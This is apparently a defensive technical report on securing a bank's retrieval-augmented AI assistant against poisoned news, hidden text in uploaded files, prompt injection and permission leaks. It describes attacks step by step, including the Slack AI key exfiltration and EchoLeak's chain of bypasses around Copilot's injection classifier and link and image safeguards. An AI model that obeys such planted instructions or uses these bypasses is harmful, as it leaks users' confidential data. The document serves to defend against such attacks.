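The 90% figure comes from copies of the two systems that the researchers built from published descriptions. The copies searched frozen archives of 3,000 to 4,500 passages, where a single article has far less competition than on the live web. Even when a system read the article, its forecast didn't always change. When the systems did their own searching, the attack reversed 33% and 41% of opposing stock forecasts, and 63% and 74% of political ones.

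Checking the system's track record would not reveal the attack. Stock forecasts were right 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. When the attacker guessed the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when the attacker guessed right, it rose from 46% to 86%. The two effects largely cancelled out because the attacker guessed right about half the time.

The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a further model call that reviews the ten agents' forecasts. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, but no rule made the system adjust its forecast in response. The system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor states high confidence. This happened in 15 of the 180 runs where the system did its own searching, and 11 of those 15 forecasts moved towards the false article.

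### What the defences cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences separately and then combined them. In passage filtering, the model checks each retrieved passage and drops those it classifies as fabricated. In partitioned retrieval, the program splits the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median, so one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts reversed and the share of decisions that each defence changed when there was no attack. The figures in brackets show how many decisions changed when the researchers ran the undefended system again.

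| Defence | Reversed by one invented article | Decisions changed without an attack | Reversed by an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 23% (74% undefended) | 27% (18%) | 32%, using a real article with one fact changed |
| Partitioning | 14% (82% undefended) | 21% (9%) | 38%, using four differently framed articles |
| Both | 11% | 29% (9%) | 18%, using sixteen copies of a real article with one fact changed |

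The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read and needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. It abstained in 76% of cases, up from 62%. With the defence, 29% of decisions changed. A plain re-run changes 9%, so about 20 percentage points of the change are due to the defence.

The defeat by sixteen copies is less certain than the 18% suggests, because the confidence interval runs from 8% to 29% and the system reverses about 9% of forecasts with no attack. The 11-point rise from four copies to sixteen is better established, but its interval still runs from 2 to 20 points on 42 questions. Protection probably weakens as copies accumulate, but this test doesn't establish by how much. According to Zhang and Stadie, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) similarly found that partitioning failed with smaller open models once the attacker's articles formed a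 majority.

An article with one changed fact is the most worrying kind for the bank, because it is the news equivalent of the 90-day notice. Filtering removed only 35% of such articles, and the rest looked like competent journalism because only one detail had been changed. Fetching the article from its original publisher would work better than filtering, because that version contains the original figure.

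The bank can use partitioning because it controls its own index. An assistant that searches the open web can't partition the web, so it can only use the filter.

### Altered headlines

Some attacks change a genuine news item in ways a human reader can't see. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered headlines on a single day in two ways, by swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin one, and by adding hidden text. Models in a trading system scored whether the headlines were good or bad for a stock, and the system combined those scores with a price forecast. Ren and colleagues report that annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, misclassified 67% or 99% of the headlines, depending on the method.

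The lookalike letters work because a computer stores the two versions of "a" as different characters, so a company's name or the word "upgrade" may no longer match anything in the model's training. An invented arrest can't be detected from the characters in the text. Intake code can convert lookalikes to standard letters and reject headlines that mix alphabets within a word, while losing almost no genuine news. It should do this before it computes embeddings or checks for duplicates, because swapping one letter per sentence can also make the duplicate check miss a copy.

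### The dispute over the Pravda network

It is disputed whether anyone deliberately floods the news supply to reach AI systems. Most of the dispute concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that it was writing for chatbots rather than people.

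The audit used 15 false claims, according to *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 48% of the responses debunked the claim and 18% were inconclusive. NewsGuard's method mixes neutral questions with leading ones and with requests from a user who wants to spread the falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says this mix reflects how people use chatbots. Even if it does, the bank can't tell from the 33% figure how often a neutral question brings back a false answer.

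NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. That audit tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news in general rather than repeating the Pravda test, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the network's influence has faded. NewsGuard reported a more direct sign of influence from spring 2026, when Mistral's chatbot Le Chat was asked a leading question about an invented typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier. It repeated the story and cited a Pravda site.

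The rival explanation is that chatbots repeat such claims mainly when reliable outlets have written little on the subject, so a search finds little besides the propaganda page. If so, the network has less influence than it is credited with, and the remedy is more good reporting. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

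In July 2026, NPR also ran a test with NewsGuard that asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Claude's failed answers included state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. That last finding is consistent with both sides' explanations, since such sources will appear more often when someone has flooded the subject and also when nobody else has covered it.

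A comparison between languages has the same weakness. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated the same pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems available in each language. But Mandarin has more state-sponsored material and probably less independent reporting on these subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

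An experiment could separate them. Let $e(n,r)$ be the share of false answers, where $n$ is 1 if the network's pages are in the search index and 0 if they are not, and $r$ does the same for reliable coverage of the claim. The two effects are then

$$\text{network effect} = e(1,0) - e(0,0), \qquad \text{coverage effect} = e(1,0) - e(1,1).$$

If removing the network's pages sharply reduces false answers while coverage stays thin, the network is causing them. If the false answers persist, the claim is coming from elsewhere, perhaps another site or the model's own guess. The network and thin coverage could both have large effects, because flooding should work best where there is little else to find.

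Only someone who controls a search index can run this test cleanly. Outsiders could come close by asking the same questions every day, saving every page the chatbot cites, and comparing answers before and after the first fact-check appears. They would also need some false claims that the network never published, to measure how often chatbots get such claims wrong without the network's influence.

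The bank doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because under both explanations the system is vulnerable on obscure subjects that few reliable outlets cover. It can easily block the network's known domains, but the list needs upkeep. NewsGuard counted 370 sites, 286 of them active in April 2026. Blocking also misses claims repeated on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, so a system that blocks those sites may still read their claims on Wikipedia.

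### Counting origins

The usual protection against a false report is to look for a second report. This works only if the second report has a separate origin, and articles are easy to copy. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors push multilingual biolab hoax targeting Armenia* (2025) describes how identical articles promoting an event in Australia appeared on more than 160 websites within two days.

Bayes' rule shows how much a copy adds. For reports $r_1$ to $r_n$ of a claim that is either true ($T$) or false ($F$),

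$$\frac{P(T \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(F \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_i \mid T, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})}{P(r_i \mid F, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})}.$$

Each factor is how many times more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the earlier reports. The factor may be large for the first report, but it is 1 for a site that republishes everything an agency sends, because the site would have run the story either way.

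Suppose the bank gives a 2% chance that its regulator changed the filing period this month, and a news report of the change is 20 times as likely if the change is real than if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 29%. Five independent reports would raise it above 99.99%, but one report and four automatic copies leave it at 29%. A program that counts all five articles as independent would be almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

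Grouping copies by their wording is the easy part. The code can break each article into overlapping runs of five words and measure the overlap between two articles as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs. Verbatim copies score 1 and light edits score high. A thorough rewrite scores near 0, and so would Zhang and Stadie's four framings of one invented event. For those, the code has to look at other signs of a shared origin, such as a credit line, a link, or the same quotation.

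The safer rule counts an article as a new origin only if the pipeline can identify its own first-hand basis, such as an interview the reporter conducted or a court document the outlet obtained, and the bank had approved the outlet before the story broke. Without the approval requirement, an attacker could set up several new sites and have each claim its own anonymous source. The pipeline can safely use a credit line to merge an article into an existing group, but it must not give the article the agency's label on that basis, because a credit line, like a letterhead, can be forged.

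Zhang and Stadie propose requiring several independent sources, with near-duplicates counted as one, and Wang and Saxena propose requiring separate feeds to agree. Neither study tested its proposal, so the case for both rests on reasoning. Zhang and Stadie note that nobody has measured how much genuine news their rule would discard. Exclusive stories would be most affected, because they have only one source at first.

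### How long to hold a claim

If a report makes a consequential claim, the bank can hold it until the claim is confirmed at the primary source, which is the body that must have acted for the claim to be true. That source is the official register for a filing deadline and might be the prosecutor or a court for an arrest.

Waiting has a cost too. Let $p$ be the probability that the report is true, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is false, and $D$ the cost of the delay if it is true. Holding is the better choice when

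$$(1-p)\,L > p\,D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{L}{L+D}.$$

Suppose a late filing costs the bank $200,000, and a day's delay in learning of an extension costs $500 in needless hurry. The bank should then hold a report of an extension unless it is more than 99.75% sure the report is true. If the report is instead that the period has shrunk to 10 days, acting on it when it is false costs $500, and ignoring it when it is true leads to a late filing. The threshold drops to 0.25%, so the bank should pass the report to staff at once, marked as unconfirmed. A trading agent has a harder choice, because when prices move within minutes, the cost of waiting, $D$, may be as large as the loss from acting on a false report, $L$.

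A short hold would have been long enough to catch some well-known fake reports. For example, the SEC's chair denied the false bitcoin announcement 15 minutes after it appeared. But obscure claims may go undenied for weeks, so when a hold expires, the system should send the claim to a person and never release it automatically.

Primary sources also need care. Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the issuer has signed, such as a filing in EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. But Zhang and Stadie cite a case from May 2015 in which someone used EDGAR to file a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, and Avon's shares rose 20%. EDGAR showed that somebody had filed the offer, but confirming it would have meant checking who the bidder was and whether Avon had received anything.

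### Five articles from one wire report

Suppose the forger behind the 90-day notice now targets news feeds. At 8:55 one morning, a press-release service publishes a forged announcement, in the regulator's name, that the filing period has been extended from 30 days to 90. By noon the bank's pipeline has collected five articles about it.

| Time | Article | What the pipeline finds |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | The agency's report | Attributes the news to "a statement", and quotes the press release |
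| 9:10 | A national newspaper | Same text, with the agency's credit line |
| 9:14 | A regional news site | Same text, shortened, with no credit |
| 9:40 | A trade magazine | New wording, same quotation, link to the newspaper |
| 11:05 | A finance site | Summary that says "several outlets report" the change |

All five reports come over genuine connections from outlets on the bank's list. The pipeline groups the first three because their text overlaps. It adds the magazine's report because of the link and the shared quotation, and the finance site's because it names no source of its own. It records a single origin for the group, an unverified press release.

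If the assistant had counted articles, it would have had five sources for the 90-day period. Those articles could also have filled all five places in the prompt, leaving no room for the rule itself, so the search should return at most one article from the group.

The claim concerns a deadline, so the code checks the Federal Register and finds no new rule. The eCFR still lists the deadline as 30 days. The pipeline holds the claim, keeps answering "30 days", and alerts the compliance team. At 1 pm a reporter at a different news agency publishes an interview with the regulator's press office, which denies the change. The interview is a second origin that contradicts the first.

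If the extension had been real, the rule would have appeared in the Register, perhaps the next day, and the bank would have spent that day working to a deadline that no longer applied. The five articles would still need attention after the denial, because some outlets will correct or withdraw them and others will leave them online.

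## Uploaded files and hidden instructions

When an employee uploads a file, the bank knows who delivered it but often not who wrote it. A licensed feed carries one agency's output under a contract, while the upload folder collects whatever clients, consultants and strangers have sent to staff. The bank can tell from the login which account uploaded which file and when, but not which lawyer drafted a client's letter or what template the lawyer started from.

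Even a file's publisher may not know everything in it. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Rich Turrin describes a report on bank tokenized deposits with transparent text on its cover and on page 9. The text contained instructions for AI summarisers on what to say about RWA.io, the report's author. RWA.io was as surprised as Turrin.

Suppose a client forwards a consultant's guide to filing duties as a Word file. The visible text correctly gives the deadline as 30 days, but someone has added a hidden paragraph saying it is now 90. An employee reads the guide, finds nothing wrong and uploads it.

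### What the parser reads

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller files that store the words, their formatting and their positions separately. Word combines them to draw the page. A retrieval system's parser usually extracts the text without drawing the page. It needs rules for which parts to read, whether to apply number formatting, and how to order text from separate boxes.

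Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested which text ten widely used parsers extract from Office files. Li put a unique marker string in each of many places where an Office file can hold text, then searched each parser's output for the markers. In 19 kinds of place, at least one parser extracted text that a reader doesn't see in the normal view. In 12 others, at least one dropped text that a reader does see. None of the ten matched the reader's view everywhere.

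| Feature of the file | What a person sees | What a parser may deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Word text with the "hidden" setting | Nothing | The text, run together with the words around it |
| A footer with a pump's pressure limit | "80 psi" | Nothing |
| A number format that divides by a thousand | $1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Text boxes on a slide, stored in reverse order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" |
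| A font with altered letter shapes | Harmless text or a blank | The characters stored in the file |
| Zero-width characters inside a word | The word | A string that may match no word |
| A scanned page with a text layer | A picture of the page | Whatever the layer contains |

The font trick works because a font maps each character code to a shape. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes how an attacker can change that map to hide text from users while models still read it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) points out that PDFs can also mislead a model without any hidden text, for instance when the text is stored in a different order than it appears on the page.

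Hidden text is hard to filter out of scans because their text layer is normally invisible. Scanning software recognises the words in the picture and stores them behind it so that people can search the file. A filter that removes all invisible text would strip a legitimate scan of its searchable text, but a parser that relies on the layer will read a "90" stored behind a picture of a "30". It's safer to discard the layer and run text recognition again on the picture. Recognition software occasionally misreads digits, so the bank should still have a person check any deadline or amount that comes from a scan.

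### How often the difference reaches an answer

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily such text gets through parsing. It covers obfuscation attacks, which corrupt genuine text for the machine but leave it readable to people, and injection attacks, which add text that people can't see. Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code released with the study, obfuscates text with zero-width characters, lookalike letters, added accents and reversed character order. It hides injected text by making it transparent or shrinking it to nothing.

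Castagnaro and colleagues tested 19 attack techniques on Word, HTML and PDF files with five parsers popular in RAG systems. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also tested the attacks on six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and report high success rates. The 74.4% figure comes from the parser tests, so it doesn't measure how likely the guide's hidden paragraph is to change an officer's answer. Their toolkit includes a file scanner, but the four techniques listed as detectable are all forms of obfuscation, so the scanner might well let the guide through.

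Li measured how five crafted files affected systems' answers. Each file exploited a different mismatch between what the page shows and what the parser reads, and none contained an instruction. In October 2026, Li gave each file to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times per system, and counted an attack as successful if the response adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. Attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The attack using the number format succeeded most often, at 88%.

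Products from the same company differed widely. Google's Gemini assistant failed in every trial and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. Anthropic's Claude assistant failed in 80% and Claude Code in 24%. The two agents that did well unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, while the two that did badly relied on standard extraction. The 400 trials used only a few documents, so the results are better evidence of which products a given trick fools than of how often hidden text works in general.

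A better model wouldn't have fixed this. When Li gave text from a standard parser to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, all three repeated the false reading in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the individual items, but they matched because the parser had left those unscaled too.

### The hidden-content ratio

RAGShield, the attestation system for government retrieval, also includes a simple test for hidden text. A program cleans the document by removing zero-width characters, hidden layers and invisible web elements, and Patil defines the hidden-content ratio as

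$$\delta(d) = 1 - \frac{|\text{normalize}(d)|}{|d_{\text{raw}}|},$$

where the bars mean length, the numerator is the cleaned text and the denominator is the raw text. The system flags a document if the ratio exceeds 5% and blocks it above 20%.

The consultant's guide would pass easily. Its raw text is about 100,000 characters long, and the hidden paragraph takes up 500 of them, roughly 80 words:

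$$\delta = 1 - \frac{99{,}500}{100{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

A file stays within the 5% limit if it has at least 19 visible characters for every hidden one. Hiding 500 characters takes only 9,500 visible ones, or about four pages. An attacker whose file is too short can add harmless pages.

Computing the ratio for each chunk would remove most of that dilution. If the hidden paragraph lands in a chunk of 1,500 characters, the ratio is 33%, well over the blocking limit. But very short insertions would still get through. In one of Li's files, a hidden "un" before "authorized" reversed the verdict of a compliance report, and two characters in 1,500 is a ratio of only 0.1%. The ratio also can't detect the number format or the reordered text boxes, since neither adds hidden text.

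The same limits would block many legitimate files. Li examined 2,229 Office files from public collections and found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations and hidden text in 7% of the Word documents. If the cleaning step counts notes as hidden, it would block any presentation whose notes make up more than a fifth of its text. A legitimate scan whose only text is the invisible layer would count as 100% hidden text.

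Patil's tests provide little support for the 5% and 20% limits. They included only eight documents with hidden text, and Patil's cleaning code strips zero-width characters but not the other kinds of hidden content.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A more direct test works out what a person would see and compares that with what the parser extracted. Li's defence, Prism, does this for Office files in two stages. The file format's specification determines most of what appears on the page, such as whether text is hidden and how a number is displayed, so Prism first works that out from the file in about 0.5 milliseconds. Where the specification leaves the layout open, Prism renders the page with two different programs, has a model transcribe the images, and flags any disagreement. This second stage takes about 12 seconds.

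Prism restored the reader's view in all five attack files and in 28 more that Li created to vary the wording and the hiding place. However, Li designed both the attacks and the defence. The fast stage doesn't yet cover text in spreadsheet charts or the contents of presentations. Text in a half-point font, too small to see, got past both the fast stage and a version of the slow stage that read a PDF's text layer instead of a picture of the page. Li hasn't tested the version that reads the picture on such text.

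Prism can check an existing parser or replace it. As a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those contained a real discrepancy, such as text outside the visible slide. The files came from a parser project's test collection, so the rate may differ for a bank's files. In Li's larger sample, 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value, and most parsers would get those values wrong.

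Replacing the parser suits a retrieval index better, because the index then contains only what a reader would see. Processing time depends on the mix of files. About 21% of the Word documents in Li's sample contained text boxes or drawings that need the slow stage. At that rate, rendering and transcribing would take about 42 minutes per 1,000 Word files. Nearly every presentation would need that stage too.

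*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for PDFs and web pages that found the hidden text in all 26 of its synthetic test documents. Each document contained an instruction to a model, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch a hidden false date.

### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Unlike a hidden false date, a hidden instruction can make the assistant reveal other people's documents. Researchers demonstrated this on two widely used workplace products.

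The first was Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages. The security firm PromptArmor described the attack in August 2024 in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. An attacker with an account in the company's workspace created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Slack AI searched public channels even for users who had never joined them. When another user asked for an API key (a password that software uses) stored in a private channel, the search put the key and the attacker's instruction in the same prompt. Slack AI then displayed a fake error message with a link that sent the key to the attacker's server when clicked. The answer cited only the victim's private channel, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

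PromptArmor reported this on 14 August. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that all members can search public channels by design. The point about search was true, but it didn't address the fact that a stranger's public message could control how a private one was used. Slack (2024) then announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August, but didn't describe the change. It said the attack worked only under "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data.

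On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began reading uploaded files. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need an account, because an employee could download a PDF with a hidden instruction and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and never tried this attack.

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without an account and without the victim clicking anything. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs sent an employee one email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and the search returned part of that email, instructions in the email led Copilot to copy the most sensitive information from its prompt into the address of an image. The employee's browser automatically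 tried to load the image, which sent the information out. Anything in the prompt was at risk, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses the attack as a chain of ways around several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier was supposed to stop injected instructions, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on one of those domains would fetch an outside address. The email also got Copilot to leave it out of the cited sources.

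Getting the email retrieved was the easy part, because it was long and repeated its instructions under many everyday workplace headings. Once it was split into chunks, a wide range of questions would each match at least one of them. A client could do the same with a long appendix to a letter.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

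Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes another command injection flaw, in the same technical class as EchoLeak. The flaw let an outsider obtain information from Copilot over a network, but Microsoft doesn't say in its one-sentence description whether the attack used a planted document.

Hidden instructions also appear on ordinary websites, though rarely. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. In that survey, models followed the instructions at most about 8% of the time. The paper also cites a report by the security team Unit 42 that hidden instructions on web pages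 led AI agents to make payments and delete databases.

### Detectors of injected instructions

EchoLeak was a single, carefully designed attack that got past Microsoft's classifier. Rai compared several detectors on a larger scale, using 659 pairs of a user's question and a retrieved passage. One language model generated the pairs, and a second checked the labels. Rai also trained a new detector for the comparison on similar examples. It is based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and runs on a bank's own hardware.

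| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 31.2% | 12.9% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 56.3% | 45.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 88.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained by Rai | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Prompt-Guard, a Meta model built to detect hidden instructions, caught 90% of attacks but also flagged most harmless text, because manuals and how-to guides are full of commands. Rai's model reads the user's question along with the passage to help it tell attacks from harmless commands. In a harder test, each of 120 sentences appeared once in a passage where it belonged and once as an attack. For example, "Delete all previous output" is ordinary advice in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news story. Rai's model classified both versions correctly for 75% of the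 sentences, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier and 9% for Prompt-Guard.

If ten of every 10,000 uploaded chunks contained injected instructions, Rai's model would probably flag all ten and about 260 harmless chunks. Prompt-Guard would flag about 6,900 harmless chunks.

The detector's error rates could be worse at a bank. Rai didn't test the model on financial or legal documents, where sentences such as "Disregard the notice of 3 March" are routine. The training and test examples came from the same generator, and some attack templates appear in both sets. Rai also didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. The model is public, so an attacker can download it and keep rewriting an instruction until the model fails to flag it. An attacker can also copy EchoLeak's method and address the instruction to a human reader.

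No detector of this kind protects against false facts. When Rai ran the trained model on 300 passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, it flagged two. The untrained version had flagged 14%, so training it to recognise instructions apparently made it less likely to flag anything else. The trained model would almost certainly miss the guide's hidden paragraph about 90 days.

Rai's model takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to classify a single passage, so running it when a user asks a question would delay every answer. The bank could instead run it at intake, before there is a question to include. Without the question, the model still detected 98.7% of attacks, and the false alarm rate rose only to 3.8%.

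### A safe intake for uploads

The bank should first open each file in isolation, because parsers are complicated and a malicious file may crash one, exhaust its memory or take control of it. The intake code should run the parser in a disposable environment with no network connection, no passwords and no access to the index, and with limits on running time, memory and unpacked size. Only plain text and page images should leave that environment. A malware scan is still worth doing, but it wouldn't catch any of Li's files, which are valid documents without malicious code.

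Next, the code compares the rendered pages with the extracted text and indexes only what a reader can see. It stores hidden text outside the index as evidence. The bank could reasonably make an exception for speaker notes, provided the code labels each chunk made from them as speaker notes. In the guide, the comparison would isolate the 500 hidden characters however long the file is.

The upload then goes into storage that only the uploader can search, provided the search system enforces permissions. This keeps a bad file out of colleagues' answers but doesn't protect the uploader. EchoLeak's email was in the victim's own mailbox, and it did damage because Copilot combined it with the victim's other documents. Until someone has reviewed a file, the assistant should answer questions about it from that file alone, in a fresh conversation, so that there is no other data for a hidden instruction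 to expose. The uploader can't then ask how a client's letter compares with the current rule, so the bank may want a quick review for files that need such comparisons.

Most uploads should never enter the shared index. A client's letter usually matters to one officer for a few days, and files kept out of the index don't need to be reviewed for it. If an employee thinks colleagues need a file, a second employee should decide whether to add it.

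The reviewer has to see the extracted text beside the rendered page, with the differences marked. A reviewer who sees only the page could miss hidden text, as did the employee who read the guide and found nothing wrong. The reviewer also needs any detector alarms and the record of who uploaded the file and how they obtained it. Approval should apply to the extracted text, identified by its hash, because a different parser can produce different text from the same file. If the bank updates its parser and the text changes, the file should go back to the reviewer.

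Promoting a file to the shared index must not give it a more trusted source label. The guide would enter the index as "consultant's guide, received from a client", with its date and the reviewer's name, because the reviewer has confirmed what the text is but not who wrote it.

The reviewer would refuse the guide because of the hidden paragraph and ask the client where the guide came from. If the consultant had instead written "90 days" in plain view, the page and the extracted text would match and no detector would flag it. The reviewer would have to check the deadline against the official rule, and could then leave the guide out because the index already has the rule.

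## Controlling who can read and write the index

Once a document is in the shared index, the search system must control who can retrieve it. The bank's index holds public rules that any employee can read, client files, and a memo about an internal investigation that only six people may see. If a trainee asks the assistant whether any client is under investigation, that memo will probably match the question better than any other document.

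The usual mistake is to check the application's permissions but not the user's. The assistant logs in to the index under its own account, which can read everything because the assistant serves everyone. If it doesn't pass on the user's identity, a trainee can get a memo they aren't allowed to read. Microsoft's guidance for Azure AI Search describes two checks. The first is whether the application may read the index. For the second, the application sends the user's login token with each query, and the service compares it with the permissions stored with each document.

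Checking permissions before the program assembles the prompt is safer than asking the model to keep the memo secret, because the model never receives the memo. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, calls defences such as prompt sanitisation and output filtering "fundamentally probabilistic" and argues for deterministic enforcement. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small adjustments to a model's internal activations for each level of permission, but the model still disclosed restricted information in up to 2.5% of test cases.

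### Filtering after the search

The simplest check searches the whole index and then drops the chunks that the user may not see. Suppose an officer may read 5% of the chunks and the system retrieves ten. If permissions are unrelated to similarity, the expected number left and the chance that none is left are

$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The officer would get no documents about 60% of the time, even if the index held dozens of permitted chunks that answered the question. Retrieving 200 candidates would leave ten permitted chunks on average, but fewer than ten a little under half the time. The application would need to retrieve about 310 candidates for a 95% chance of at least ten permitted chunks. Most of those candidates would be restricted chunks, which the application would then hold in memory and might write to its logs.

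Permissions are often related to similarity, so officers who ask about their own clients will get better results than the formula predicts, and the trainee who asks about the investigation will get worse ones. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) proposes a way to measure this relationship.

The formula came close in an experiment by Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. They divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine access policies, so a user with one policy was allowed to read 11% of them. Without a filter, the user was allowed to read about 14% of the retrieved chunks. Recall, the share of relevant permitted material that the search found, rose from 0.28 without a filter to 0.44 when the program removed the forbidden documents before ranking.

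*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of RAG defences and concludes that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. It cites an experiment in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

### Filtering inside the database

The database can apply the permission check itself, so that forbidden chunks never reach the application. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared this design with filtering in the application, using 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants, meaning customers or departments that share a system but not their data. When the application did the filtering, 0.2% of 1,000 queries returned another tenant's documents. With row-level filtering in the PostgreSQL database, none did.

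That difference amounts to two queries, and the leaks came from filter bugs that the researchers simulated, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. The stronger argument for the database is that one rule there can cover every query that any program sends. But the study's example query specifies the tenant in its own text, and a programmer could forget that condition. True row-level security attaches the rule to the table. Even then, the assistant must not connect as the table's owner, because PostgreSQL exempts owners from the rule by default.

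*Securing the Agent* (2026) tested isolation more directly, with 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another department's documents. A query counted as a leak if it returned any unauthorised chunk. Liu and colleagues report that enforcing permissions in the database eliminated leakage in this test too. The bank could run the same kind of test every night with dummy accounts.

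Filtering in the database prevents leaks but doesn't automatically fix recall. Large indexes usually rely on approximate search, which follows links between neighbouring embeddings instead of comparing the question with every chunk. In pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension that Budigi and Sirigiri used, the filter runs after this scan. In an example from the documentation, as republished by pgEdge, a filter matches 10% of rows, so on average four of the default 40 candidates remain. The officer with access to 5% would get two on average.

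Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep scanning until it has found enough permitted rows or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains. Budigi and Sirigiri used version 0.6.0, which lacks this feature. They report that filtering in the database cut the typical time for a search by tenant and category from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds, but they don't report recall, so some of the faster searches may have returned fewer results.

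An exact search over only the permitted rows avoids the recall problem and can be fast when there are few such rows. However, *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* found that pgvector often used the approximate index even when an exact scan would have taken about as long and missed nothing.

### What a correct filter can still reveal

A filter that never returns a forbidden row can still reveal what the row contains. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed this for PostgreSQL's row-level security. To save time, the database may look for rows matching the user's query before it checks permissions. If a hidden row matches, the permission check takes slightly longer, and the user can measure the delay.

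An employee with direct access to the database could work out the size of a hidden transaction by timing queries. A query for amounts between $0 and $500,000 runs slowly if there is a match, so the employee can keep halving the range and trying again. About 20 yes-or-no answers identify a whole-dollar amount of up to $1 million, though each answer takes several queries because network delays add noise. Espiritu and Cash also reconstructed entire hidden rows by combining conditions.

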